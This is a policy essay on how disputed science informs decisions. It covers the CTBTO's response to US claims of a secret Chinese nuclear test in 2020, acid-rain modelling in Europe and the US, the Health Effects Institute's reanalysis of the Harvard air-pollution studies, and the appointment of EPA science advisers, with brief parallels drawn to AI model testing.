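On 8 August 2019 an explosion at Nyonoksa, a military test site in northern Russia, killed at least five scientists. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) attributes the explosion to the recovery of a nuclear-powered missile after a test. Seismometers in Norway detected the blast. Norwegian air samplers then found a rise in radioactive iodine but no other fission products, which was suggestive but not decisive.

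Two days after the explosion, the two nearest Russian radionuclide stations, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data to Vienna. Two more, at Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped on 13 August. The CTBTO made the outage public and said the operators had reported communication problems. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the accident was none of the CTBTO's business and that sending the data was voluntary. Bilibino and Zalesovo resumed transmitting within about a week and began sending the missing data.

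Ryabkov had a legal case, because the accident was not a nuclear test and the treaty was not in force. But the episode showed that a government could switch off the stations most likely to embarrass it. The CTBTO could only tell everyone that the stations had stopped sending data and rely on stations in other countries. It did not accuse Russia of hiding anything and kept working with it. In 2025 the CTBTO was renewing equipment at Bilibino and held a course at Dubna for the operators of other Russian stations.

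The CTBTO also has little power over other host countries. Of the 89 hosts, 50 have signed an agreement covering their stations, and 42 of these agreements are in force. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* cites a 2020 US complaint that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors. If the CTBTO accused a host of cheating, the host would have a strong reason to stop sending data, which is a practical argument for leaving accusations to governments.

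Member states also pay for the network. The 2025 budget was about $139 million, and members kept it at the same figure for 2026, a cut after inflation. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had collected about 84 percent of that year's dues, compared with about 94 percent a year earlier. Host countries must maintain the 120 auxiliary seismic stations themselves, and some poorer ones cannot afford it. The network did gain full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time after engineers repaired an undersea cable near Diego Garcia, according to the CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* (2026).

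Outside researchers have less access to the data than governments do. They can apply for a free contract to use particular recordings, but only 60 people in 13 countries had one at the end of 2025. Most independent scientists have to check the CTBTO's claims against whatever their own instruments, or nearby instruments with open data, recorded.

### Inspections that nobody can request

Once the treaty is in force, a government that suspects a test will be able to demand an explanation or request an on-site inspection. At least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council would have to approve the inspection. Inspectors could then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres that is no more than 50 kilometres across. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) describes how they could look for a hidden cavity by measuring small changes in gravity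 and in the ground's electrical resistance, or by sending artificial vibrations through the rock. The CTBTO chose Namibia to host a full rehearsal in 2026, the first since 2014.

Nobody can request a real inspection until the nine remaining states ratify the treaty. So governments have the right to reach a verdict on a small event, but they lack the treaty's best means of gathering evidence for it.

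### The alleged test of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly conducted nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling to muffle the explosions. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct US accusation that China had violated the test-ban treaty. China has signed but not ratified the treaty. Its foreign ministry called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. President Donald Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

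The CTBTO's executive secretary, Robert Floyd, responded the same day in a statement quoted by Rodgers and Bermudez in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. Floyd said that the network could detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and that it had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at the time in question. Later, more detailed analysis had not changed that finding.

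On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. Yeaw placed the event at Lop Nur, China's test site, about 450 miles from the station. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, Yeaw says there is "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. Yeaw would not say how large the explosion was, or whether the government had evidence beyond the seismic readings.

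In a new statement that day, the CTBTO (2026) reported that its network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 Universal Time. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and Floyd said it was impossible "to assess the cause of these events with confidence" from these data alone.

An explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity can produce two closely spaced events, but so can ordinary earthquakes. The coordinates in the CTBTO's statement are about 59 kilometres apart. If those locations are accurate, they rule out a cavity collapse, which could not happen that far from the explosion. But the signals were so weak that the locations may be very inaccurate. Osugi puts both points more than 100 kilometres from the test site. The two points are also too far apart for a single on-site inspection to cover both.

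### Independent analyses

The Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR, which serves as Norway's national data centre, found the signal only at the station in Kazakhstan. The signal's compression waves were strong relative to its shear waves. Explosions often produce that pattern, but earthquakes can too, especially in recordings from a single station. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

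Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They noted that China could have tested elsewhere on the site, or in the tunnels without leaving visible signs. A search of geological databases found only a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 kilometres away. Kitov found what appears to be the same event in the CTBTO's bulletin, at magnitude 3.87. It happened 80 minutes after the alleged test, and Kitov considered it too strong for anyone to mistake for that test.

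Kitov also searched the network's recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020 with a more sensitive method, which compares new signals with the waveforms of known events in the same area and can find events about a tenth as large as the usual method can. The search found 30 possible events in the wider region, 12 of them on 22 June. No analyst had reviewed them, and their timing suggested that most came from open-pit mines and other industry. Kitov estimates that the bulletin is complete for this region only down to about magnitude 4, so it often omits the small events that are common there.

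### What a magnitude of 2.75 could mean

The magnitude-yield formula, mb = a + b log10(Y) with Y in kilotons, fits Lop Nur fairly well with the Semipalatinsk values a = 4.45 and b = 0.75. Waldhauser et al. report that China's underground tests there had yields of about 1 to 650 kt and magnitudes of about 4.5 to 6.5. The formula gives magnitudes of 4.45 and 6.56 for the lowest and highest of those yields. For a magnitude of 2.75, log10(Y) is (2.75 − 4.45)/0.75, or −2.27, so the yield is about 5 tonnes. Osugi cites a NORSAR estimate of 3 to 15 tonnes.

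This extrapolation goes far beyond the tests that support the formula, since even the weakest of them produced waves more than 50 times as large. If wave size rises in direct proportion to yield for very small explosions, b is 1 and the estimate is 20 tonnes. The magnitude is also uncertain, and an error of 0.3, which is plausible for a measurement from one distant station, would raise or lower the 5-tonne estimate by a factor of 2.5.

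Decoupling adds a much larger uncertainty. The factor of 70 measured in salt is still the greatest on record, according to a 2012 National Academies report that Liang cites, which expected only 20 to 40 in harder rock. Kitov gives 5 to 10 for long cavities similar to tunnels. Multiplying the estimates by these factors gives the following yields:

| Where the device exploded | Yield if b = 0.75 | Yield if b = 1 |
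|---|---|---|
| Tightly packed in rock | 5 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Tunnel-shaped cavity | 27 to 54 tonnes | 100 to 200 tonnes |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 110 to 220 tonnes | 400 to 800 tonnes |
| Large cavity in salt | 380 tonnes | 1,400 tonnes |

The yield estimate also depends on the method of correction. Adding the effect of a salt cavity to the magnitude before converting it to a yield gives about 1,600 tonnes with b = 0.75, instead of 380. NORSAR's head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR that the yield might be tens of tons without a cavity, and hundreds of tons or even a kiloton with one. Experts also disagree about the geology. Rodgers and Bermudez call Lop Nur suitable for decoupling because it is built into a salt lake, while Liang writes that China's earlier tests there were in granite and other rock.

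The estimates in the table differ by a factor of more than 250, and they all assume an explosion. According to the 2012 report, tests below 100 tonnes are useful mainly for safety experiments and simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 tonnes and 1 kiloton can help improve more advanced designs. The recording is therefore compatible with an earthquake, a small chemical blast or a militarily useful nuclear test.

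### Whether a verdict would have helped

NORSAR's response suggests that the ban on verdicts made little difference in this case, since the institute was not bound by the treaty's rule and reached no verdict either. An expert could honestly say little more from one station's signals. Better evidence probably exists outside the network. The Columbia University geophysicist Paul Richards told Science that seismologists in China surely have recordings from closer stations, most of which are closed to outsiders.

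The CTBTO's reticence did keep its data usable by both sides. US officials based their public case on data from a station in its network. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), which opposes a return to testing, cites the CTBTO's data as inconclusive. Both could rely on the same recording, as with any good boundary object, because the CTBTO had not ruled on what it meant. But this is limited evidence of credibility, since a sceptic would say that the CTBTO kept everyone's trust by avoiding any finding that would require them to act.

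Floyd's two statements did more damage than the lack of a verdict. The 6 February statement was easy to read as a denial that anything had happened. Rodgers and Bermudez cited it to support their finding of no seismic activity at Lop Nur. Eleven days later, the CTBTO reported two events and could not rule out an explosion. Osugi found it unclear why the account had changed. One likely reason is that the bulletin normally lists an event only if at least three stations detect it, so it would have omitted two events that registered at one station.

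The 500-tonne threshold was also a poor answer to an allegation of decoupling, because it applies to explosions in close contact with the rock. If a cavity reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, a test would have to reach 10 to 20 kilotons to look like an ordinary 500-tonne test. The network can sometimes do better near a known test site, where analysts can compare new signals with recordings of past explosions. Liang quotes a 2020 report that this might allow detection down to a few tons, but detecting a signal that small does not establish what caused it. The CTBTO could have said on 6 February that its network would probably miss the kind of test DiNanno described. An AI testing institute that finds no dangerous capability in a model should likewise say what its tests could have missed.

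The CTBTO could also have given governments more help without judging China. For example, seismologists might have agreed that an explosion was three times as likely as an earthquake to produce a signal like this one. A government that had put the chance of a test that day at 10 percent should then raise its estimate to 25 percent, and one that had put it at 50 percent should raise it to 75 percent. The CTBTO could publish the factor of three and leave the initial estimates to governments, which can base them on intelligence from spies and satellites. Nobody has established such a figure for the 2020 events, and data from one station may not be enough to calculate it.

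Governments that reach their own verdicts can be wrong. According to PISM, the CIA mistook an earthquake for a Russian test in 1997. In the Chinese case, US agencies may have evidence they have not published. The Washington Post reported in March 2026, according to UNITED24 Media, that the agencies believed China had conducted a series of very small nuclear tests in recent years. Outsiders cannot check that belief, and even if they could, seismic data would not settle the legal question. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States interprets it as banning any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, and the Arms Control Association says the five recognized nuclear powers share that understanding. Under this interpretation, a test could violate the treaty with a yield far too small for any seismometer to detect.

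In October 2026 the Arms Control Association said that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations and that Trump's plan to resume testing was still a threat. According to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), a 179th state had ratified the treaty by September, but it was not one of the nine that must still ratify before the treaty can enter into force.

Governments and scientists have looked for ways to reduce the uncertainty without the treaty. On 30 September the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the blast imitated a decoupled test. Such experiments could narrow the range of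 yields that fit a given signal, but the results may not apply to the rock at Lop Nur.

Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported on 6 October that the Trump administration was also pushing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China. Any xenon from June 2020 would have decayed long ago. But if the visitors could install seismometers, as American scientists did around Semipalatinsk in 1986, experts would no longer have to judge the next small event from a single station 450 miles away.

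## What makes research usable by opposing sides? Acid rain and vehicle exhaust

The test-ban network gives rival governments data and leaves them to interpret it. Scientists who studied air pollution found it harder to stay neutral, because almost any figure they published implied that somebody should pay for cleaner chimneys or engines. Coal-fired power stations give off sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which turn into acids in the air and can fall hundreds of kilometres away, so a power station in one country could damage lakes in another.

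European and American governments both paid for large research programmes on acid rain. The European work became the basis of a treaty, while Congress passed a major law in 1990 with little help from the American programme.

### Who pollutes whom

In 1977 the United Nations' economic commission for Europe set up EMEP, a programme that measures air pollution across the continent and models how the wind carries it. Scientists can combine these measurements and models with countries' emission figures to produce a source-receptor matrix, a table of how much of each country's pollution lands at home and in every other country. Governments from both sides of the Cold War adopted a convention on cross-border air pollution in 1979, and EMEP gave them a common set of figures to argue from.

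Twenty-one countries agreed in 1985 to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by 30 percent by 1993. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* points out that they reached this agreement without an integrated model. All 21 complied, but critics objected that a flat 30 percent cut ignored where the sulphur fell and how much harm it did there.

The next agreement used critical loads. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines a critical load as the highest yearly deposition that is unlikely to harm natural ecosystems in the long term. It varies with the soil, since limestone neutralizes acid and thin soil over granite hardly does. *The use of critical loads in emission reduction agreements in Europe* describes how scientists mapped these limits by balancing the acid a place receives each year against what it can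 neutralize. They used national data where it existed and a European database elsewhere. The most sensitive areas were mostly in northern and central Europe. The amount of deposition above the critical load is called the exceedance.

### A small example

The RAINS model connected these figures to costs. A team at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna with members from East and West, had begun work on it in 1983. For each square on a map of Europe, the model calculates deposition as

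D = b + t1E1 + t2E2 + …

where E1, E2 and so on are the countries' emissions, each t is the share of a country's emissions that lands on that square, and b is the background from other sources. Users can enter a set of emission cuts and see the effects, or enter a target for deposition and have the model find the cheapest cuts that meet it.

Suppose that some lakes receive 14 kilograms of sulphur per hectare each year and have a critical load of 4, so the exceedance is 10. Natural and distant sources contribute 2 kilograms, and two countries contribute 6 each:

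| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly emissions | 600,000 tonnes | 300,000 tonnes |
| Deposition on the lakes per 100,000 tonnes emitted | 1 kg per hectare | 2 kg per hectare |
| Cheap cuts | 200,000 tonnes at $200 a tonne | 150,000 tonnes at $300 a tonne |
| Further cuts | $800 a tonne | $1,000 a tonne |

A flat cut of 30 percent would cost $63 million a year and close only 36 percent of the gap between deposition and the critical load. Negotiators might aim to close 60 percent of it, which would mean lowering deposition by 6 kilograms. If both countries halved their emissions, they would reach that target for $165 million.

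The model would find a cheaper way by comparing what it costs to keep one kilogram per hectare off the lakes. The cost is $15 million with B's cheap cuts, $20 million with A's cheap cuts, $50 million with B's further cuts and $80 million with A's. If the countries make the cuts in that order until they reach the target, each removes 200,000 tonnes and the total cost is $135 million. Because more of B's sulphur lands on the lakes, B has to cut two-thirds of its emissions and A only one-third, even though a tonne costs more to remove in B.

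RAINS solved this problem for all the countries and squares at once. It could not determine whether B should pay $95 million of the total cost, or whether governments should close 60 percent of the gap rather than 50 or 80.

### Negotiating with a model

Governments kept those choices for themselves in the talks that led to the second sulphur protocol, which they signed in Oslo in 1994. Their working group asked for simulations, studied the results and then asked for different ones. The group relied mainly on RAINS, which was more developed than the other models and came from an institute that both Eastern and Western governments could trust. Many delegates had also tried it at a workshop in 1991. The group used models from Imperial College London and the Stockholm Environment Institute for comparison. Most countries eventually accepted the cuts from a scenario that closed the gap between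 1990 deposition and the critical loads by 60 percent.

At first the delegates worried about errors in the models. Later they argued more about the political assumptions they were supplying themselves, perhaps because they realized these affected the results more. Some may have complained about uncertainty only to delay a vote until they had support at home, as Collingridge and Reeve would have expected.

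IIASA's modellers had tried to make the results less sensitive to error. For example, they averaged the weather over 11 years and preferred to set targets as a share of the gap, because an error that affects every scenario partly cancels out. If the model in the example overstates all deposition by a quarter, the lakes actually receive 11.2 kilograms and the cuts remove 4.8. The cuts then close 67 percent of the gap, only modestly more than the 60 percent the model predicted.

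The next round of talks, on several pollutants at once, provides better evidence that the model changed minds. Governments had only just signed the sulphur protocol and did not plan to discuss sulphur again so soon. The modellers showed them that a package with further sulphur cuts would achieve its aims more cheaply, and the governments agreed to include those cuts in what became the Gothenburg Protocol of 1999. Negotiators for the convention and the European Union went through 11 rounds of requests and results. Anyone could run the model online, and users calculated more than 8,000 scenarios.

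IIASA's *The RAINS Model* goes further, claiming that governments could not have negotiated the later agreement without such a model. That is hard to test, and the institute has an interest in the answer. Governments may also have accepted cuts they already expected to make, in which case the model helped them more with writing down the agreement than with reaching it. Still, RAINS and the critical-load maps were successful boundary objects in the sense that they let countries with different interests argue about the same numbers.

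### Half a billion dollars of research

Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) in 1980 and gave it ten years to reduce the scientific uncertainty about acid rain and help determine whether and how to control it. Several federal agencies ran the program together, at a cost of about $500 million. It produced 27 reports on the state of the science and an integrated assessment.

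The programme had trouble turning its research into advice. Even after it appointed a new director of research in September 1985, the chairman of a House oversight subcommittee was worried enough about its progress to request a review by GAO, the congressional audit office. He wanted to know, among other things, how far the programme had assessed its own research and published the results. NAPAP's last director, James Mahoney, had about two years to finish. According to Living on the Real World's *Remembering Jim Mahoney*, he refused to ask for more time. The National Academy of Sciences, whose advice the programme had long ignored, would not oversee the work, so he recruited his own review board.

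NAPAP's main findings suited neither side, according to Reason's *No Pap* (1990). Pollution from fossil fuels had caused most of the acidification of lakes and streams in the eastern United States, which industry had denied. But only 4 percent of the lakes in the sample were acidic, and the researchers found no evidence of harm to crops, which undercut some environmentalists. Reason published this in June 1990, after the Senate had passed its version of the Clean Air Act amendments in April and the House had passed its own in May.

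### Why Congress made little use of it

In *NAPAP*, Russell, of the University of Tennessee and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called the programme's influence on the law "virtually nil". The reasons Russell gave were that NAPAP had treated research as its main product and neglected assessment, that it had communicated its results late and badly, and that politicians had wanted a law more than a full account of the problem. Russell thought any programme meant to help decision-makers should give assessment as much priority as research.

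Better timing might not have been enough. If NAPAP had published the 4 percent figure in 1988, opponents of controls would have quoted it, and supporters would have replied that acid rain had caused most of the damage to those lakes. Sarewitz would expect such an exchange. Many scientists also disputed NAPAP's account of the problem. Leading ecologists such as Gene Likens and Eville Gorham described much more serious effects, and a National Academy of Sciences committee had called acid rain an important environmental problem in 1981. People who believed that the Reagan administration was using research as an excuse for delay did not see NAPAP as a neutral source.

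Congress also needed a different kind of help than the European negotiators did. European governments had agreed in 1985 to cut sulphur and wanted to know how to divide the cuts. American politicians argued for most of the 1980s about whether to act at all. Once they decided to, they divided the cuts without a central model. The 1990 law set a national limit on sulphur dioxide from power stations and let companies trade permits, so that the companies that could cut emissions most cheaply would do so.

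Trading by the tonne doesn't account for where the sulphur lands. In the earlier example, the cheapest 400,000 tonnes of cuts would cost $125 million instead of $135 million, but they would lower deposition on the lakes by 5.5 kilograms instead of 6. Congress could accept that imprecision because it had not promised to protect particular lakes.

Some writers reject the usual verdict on NAPAP. The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* treats the 1990 amendments as its legacy, though the order of events makes a direct effect doubtful. Peterson (2004) argues that the programme's experience with peer review and quality control helped to make forest science more credible over the following decade. In *The Social Construction of Acid-Rain*, Herrick and Jamieson (1995) wrote that American analysts often cited NAPAP as a textbook example of how not to do research for policy, and feared that these analysts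 were drawing the wrong conclusions from it. Congress kept the programme and asked it to report periodically on the effects of the new law, which researchers could assess while the law was in force.

The European modellers could bring new results to the next meeting, while NAPAP delivered most of its synthesis at the end of ten years. This probably mattered, but we cannot tell from this comparison how much, because the Europeans were also working for governments that wanted an answer.

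### An institute with two sponsors

The dispute over vehicle exhaust began with less agreement than either of these. In the late 1970s the EPA and the car industry did not trust each other's research. In 1977 Congress required manufacturers to show that new vehicles did not endanger public health, and told the EPA to ban any vehicles that did. The companies therefore had to pay for health studies that the EPA would have little reason to trust.

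Charles Powers, an executive at the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, an EPA official, persuaded both sides to pay for an independent body instead, the Health Effects Institute (HEI), which opened in 1980. According to Guston and colleagues, the EPA and the industry each contributed about $3 million a year. The sponsors approved the members of the board, which then ran the institute without the sponsors' involvement. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor, was the first chairman, and the presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs also served on the board.

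HEI has two scientific committees. The research committee asks the sponsors what they need to know, invites proposals and, subject to the board's approval, selects studies and oversees them. When a study ends, the review committee obtains outside reviews and writes its own critique, which HEI publishes with the researchers' report. People who chose a study and supervised it for years may be slow to see that it has failed, so HEI gives the final review to a committee with less stake in it. A reader who suspects that a sponsor influenced the choice of topic can still read an independent judgment of the result.

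These arrangements alone did not make the research useful. In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences found that HEI's work was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. It advised the institute to improve relations with its sponsors, find some outside the car industry and worry less about keeping their contributions equal. HEI widened its board and mission, and began to reanalyse data from other people's studies.

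### The fight over the Harvard data

That last change prepared HEI for its best-known project. The Harvard Six Cities Study, published in 1993, followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that death rates were 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. In 1995, an American Cancer Society study of more than half a million people found a difference of 17 percent. Both studies linked the deaths to fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across. In 1997, the EPA relied partly on these studies when it set its first limits on such particles.

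Industry representatives and members of Congress wanted to check the results. Critics suspected the researchers had not fully allowed for smoking or lack of exercise, or had measured pollution over too few years. Some argued that the public should have access to all federally funded data. But the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality, and Harvard and the Cancer Society would not publish the records. In April 1997 a Harvard dean asked HEI to organize an independent reanalysis, and the Cancer Society later did the same.

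The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how the institute tried to satisfy both sides. Its board appointed a panel of nine experts and excluded anyone who had worked on the original studies. The panel held a workshop where the original researchers and their critics proposed questions to test. Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis, and the panel checked them for conflicts of interest, such as advocacy for or against the new limits, close collaboration with the original researchers, or work on the EPA's own review of the evidence. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

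All the parties signed an agreement on the data in March 1998. The original researchers kept ownership of their records. Krewski's team had to work in a secure computing facility and return or dispose of its copies at the end. Reviewers could see the new analyses if they promised confidentiality. The original researchers answered technical questions but took no part in the reanalysis, and HEI published their comments alongside the results.

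### What the reanalysis found

The team audited a sample of the original data and found a few errors that made no material difference. It then repeated the calculations:

| | Six Cities | American Cancer Society |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8,111 | 552,138 |
| Difference in fine particles between the most and least polluted cities (micrograms per cubic metre) | 18.6 | 24.5 |
| Original mortality ratio | 1.26 | 1.17 |
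| Reanalysed mortality ratio | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| Reanalysed ratio for a difference of 10 micrograms | 1.14 | 1.07 |

The last row puts both studies on the same scale, assuming that each extra microgram raises the death rate by the same percentage. The estimated effect in the Six Cities Study is about twice as large as in the other study. So the reanalysis could confirm that each group had calculated correctly without settling how dangerous the particles were. The Six Cities Study also covers very few places, however many people live in them.

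The team also tried many other models, because repeating a calculation cannot show whether its assumptions were wrong. Adding personal characteristics such as marital status and physical activity changed little. But the association between fine particles and mortality weakened when the team allowed for neighbouring cities tending to have similar pollution and death rates. It also weakened when they added sulphur dioxide, which was itself associated with mortality. In the Six Cities data, the association fell substantially but remained statistically significant when the team accounted for the decline in pollution over the study. The association seemed stronger among people who had not finished high school.

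HEI's reviewers agreed with the team that more than one pollutant might be responsible for the deaths, and warned that no single study of this kind could establish a cause. Industry could use those caveats, and the EPA could use the confirmation. The car makers were paying half of HEI's usual budget, yet the main result went against what many in industry had hoped for. This is good evidence that they had not bought the findings, but weaker evidence that HEI would publish something both sponsors disliked, because the EPA had reason to welcome this result.

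HEI kept studying the question, and DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009) reports that a longer analysis of the Cancer Society data found that the risk of dying from heart disease might be much higher than previously thought. But the argument over data access continued. The Six Cities researchers kept their participants' health records confidential, and Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* recounts how critics in Congress and the EPA attacked the study as "secret science". An independent check can address doubts about a study's calculations, but it can't satisfy critics who object to any use of private data.

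An outside team could examine a disputed test of an AI model on similar terms, without the company publishing the model or the test questions, but it would have to work much faster. The reanalysis appeared more than three years after Harvard asked for it, long after the EPA had set its limits. It was still useful because the agency planned to review those limits by 2002, whereas an AI company may replace its model several times in three years. The reanalysis would have taken even longer if the two sides had first had to create an institute they both trusted. HEI had been building its reputation for 17 years when the dispute began.

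### Joint funding under pressure

Tuholski (2024), in *Between Governance and Markets*, treats HEI as a model of success and concludes that environmental boundary organizations are highly effective. The evidence comes from successful cases, a weakness it shares with the early research on such bodies. HEI's recent accounts, however, allow a closer look at whether having two sponsors protects an institute when one of them changes its priorities.

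According to the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025), EPA grants for HEI's air-pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025. EPA contracts for HEI's energy research, mostly on the effects of oil and gas production, rose from $2.4 million to $5.1 million. Industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. The EPA still supplied more than half of HEI's income, but much less of it was for the work the two sponsors founded the institute to do. A single year's figures may reflect project timing more than a change of policy, but they show that a sponsor can alter what an institute studies without interfering in any result.

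In September 2025 the EPA awarded HEI a new grant of $15 million over five years, according to federal data republished by HigherGov. That averages $3 million a year, the same as the agency's contribution in the early years, although prices have roughly quadrupled since 1980. E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* describes how the agency broke up its own research office that same year. The grant record lists clean air, American energy dominance and car-industry jobs among its goals. Joint funding may have given HEI some protection that the EPA's own scientists lacked, because an administration that wanted to help car makers could justify paying for an institute they also supported.

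HEI was still running normally in November 2026, when it invited applications for research awards and for its conference the following April (Health Effects Institute, 2026). But its sponsors do not have to act on its findings. In January 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reported that the EPA would stop putting a monetary value on better health when it set pollution limits. The agency can now fund research on deaths from air pollution without counting the value of preventing them in its cost-benefit calculations.

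## Who should choose the advisers? The EPA's science committees

The EPA is free to ignore the Health Effects Institute's findings, but when it sets a national limit on an air pollutant, the law requires it to consider the advice of its own committee of outside scientists and to explain any important departure from that advice. The law also lets the head of the agency choose those scientists, and since 2017 every administration has used that power to push out advisers it inherited.

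### The law behind the committees

Congress created the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee in 1977. Under the U.S. Code's *National primary and secondary ambient air quality standards*, the EPA's administrator, who heads the agency, appoints its seven members. They must include a member of the National Academy of Sciences, a physician and someone from a state air-pollution agency. Every five years the committee reviews the limits on six common pollutants and recommends changes. The administrator makes the final decision, but must set each limit at the level needed to protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". If a rule "differs in any important respect" from the committee's recommendations, the EPA must publish its reasons. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears all challenges to national air standards, sets out this procedure in *Commonwealth of Kentucky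 v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026).

The Science Advisory Board, which Congress established in 1978, has a wider remit and less legal weight. The U.S. Code's *Science Advisory Board* requires at least nine members and lets the administrator and several congressional committees ask for the board's advice. The EPA must make certain documents available for the board to review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Protection Agency’s (EPA’s) Science Advisory Board (SAB)*. The board can criticize the science behind a proposed rule, but the EPA does not have the same duty to explain why it disagrees.

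A 1972 law on federal advisory committees requires both bodies to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". It does not specify which points of view count. A committee on air pollution could balance toxicologists against epidemiologists, universities against industry, or people who think the limits are too strict against people who think they are too weak. Some judges have doubted that courts can enforce such a vague rule.

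The EPA administrator appoints the members of both committees, and neither committee's statute limits the reasons for dismissing them. Jasanoff's *The Fifth Branch* describes how agencies and their advisers negotiate where science ends and policy begins, but an administrator who can replace the advisers has less need to negotiate with them.

### What a seat is worth

The clean-air committee's advice matters most in court. Because judges cannot run their own studies, the D.C. Circuit gives the EPA "an extreme degree of deference" on scientific data within its expertise, provided the agency explains its reasoning. An administrator who follows the committee can use its advice as that explanation, while one who rejects the advice has to argue against it in writing, and opponents will quote the committee in their briefs.

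Agreement with the committee helps an EPA standard survive judicial review, but a Foley Hoag lawyer slightly overstated this by calling it "both a necessary and sufficient condition", a remark the lawyer recalls in the firm's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026). In 2006 the EPA kept its yearly limit on fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although the committee had recommended 13 to 14. The D.C. Circuit sent the decision back in 2009 because the EPA had not explained it adequately. But in 2013 the same court accepted a health standard for ozone that was weaker than the committee had advised.

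The ban on considering costs, which the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001, makes the seats even more valuable. An administrator who thinks a stricter limit would close too many factories cannot lawfully give that as the reason for rejecting it, and has to argue that the evidence of harm is too weak. That argument is much easier to defend if the committee agrees. Administrators engaged in what Wagner calls the "science charade" therefore have a motive to choose the scientists as well as the wording.

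The committee is so small that an administrator can easily choose its majority. Suppose 80 percent of qualified scientists think a limit is too weak. A random draw of seven would have only a 3 percent chance of producing a majority that supports keeping it. An administrator who knows the candidates' views can get that majority every time by choosing from the other 20 percent. Judges who then defer to the committee are deferring partly to the administrator who picked it.

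### Secret lists and a ban on grant holders

Political appointees saw the value of these seats long before 2017. In the early 1980s, under Anne Gorsuch, EPA officials kept secret lists of the agency's scientific advisers, with remarks on their politics and on whom to drop. The lists became public in 1983, amid a larger scandal over toxic waste, and Gorsuch resigned that March. Their successors announced dismissals in press releases.

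Members of Congress later tried to change the board's membership rules through a U.S. House bill, the *EPA Science Advisory Board Reform Act of 2013*. In early 2017 the House passed a version that would have excluded anyone with a current EPA grant, but the Senate did not act on it. That October Scott Pruitt, Donald Trump's first EPA administrator, issued a directive imposing a similar ban on all the agency's advisory committees. Pruitt argued that people could not advise the EPA independently while depending on it for money, and said that members of three committees had received about $77 million in grants over three years.

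Critics replied that the EPA awards research grants through competitive review and does not pay for a particular answer. They also pointed out that the ban removed university scientists while leaving employees of regulated companies free to serve. The ban also exempted state, tribal and local agencies, so a state toxicologist whose office was partly funded by the EPA could stay.

Both kinds of tie can bias an adviser, but in different ways. A steel company saves money if limits on air pollution are loose, whoever is president, so its employee has a steady reason to doubt the evidence of harm. A grant holder who wanted to please the EPA would have had to favour looser limits under Trump and stricter ones under Joe Biden. Supporters of the ban had a better argument about self-interest within research. Scientists have a reason to find their own subject important enough to fund, and many grant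 holders wrote the studies that the committee was reviewing. The EPA could deal with the second problem by having members step aside when the committee discussed their own work, while still drawing on their knowledge of other people's research.

In February 2020 a federal judge in New York struck down the ban because the EPA had not given an adequate reason for it. In April the D.C. Circuit faulted the agency for failing to explain why it had abandoned its earlier view that grants did not disqualify an adviser. Neither court decided which conflict was worse. The EPA then gave up the policy, more than two years after using it to change the committees. GAO had meanwhile found that for some 2018 appointments the agency skipped the step in its own process where career staff record why they recommend candidates.

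### Dismissals under three administrators

The clean-air committee's seven members could not be experts in every discipline relevant to air pollution, so the committee had long worked with larger panels of specialists. In October 2018 Andrew Wheeler, who had replaced Pruitt, disbanded the panel of about 20 experts on particles. The EPA said the committee could do the review itself and that this would help it finish on time. Critics answered that the seven members did not know enough epidemiology. In April 2019 the committee itself asked for the panel back, or one like it. Wheeler instead gave it a pool of consultants who answered questions in writing.

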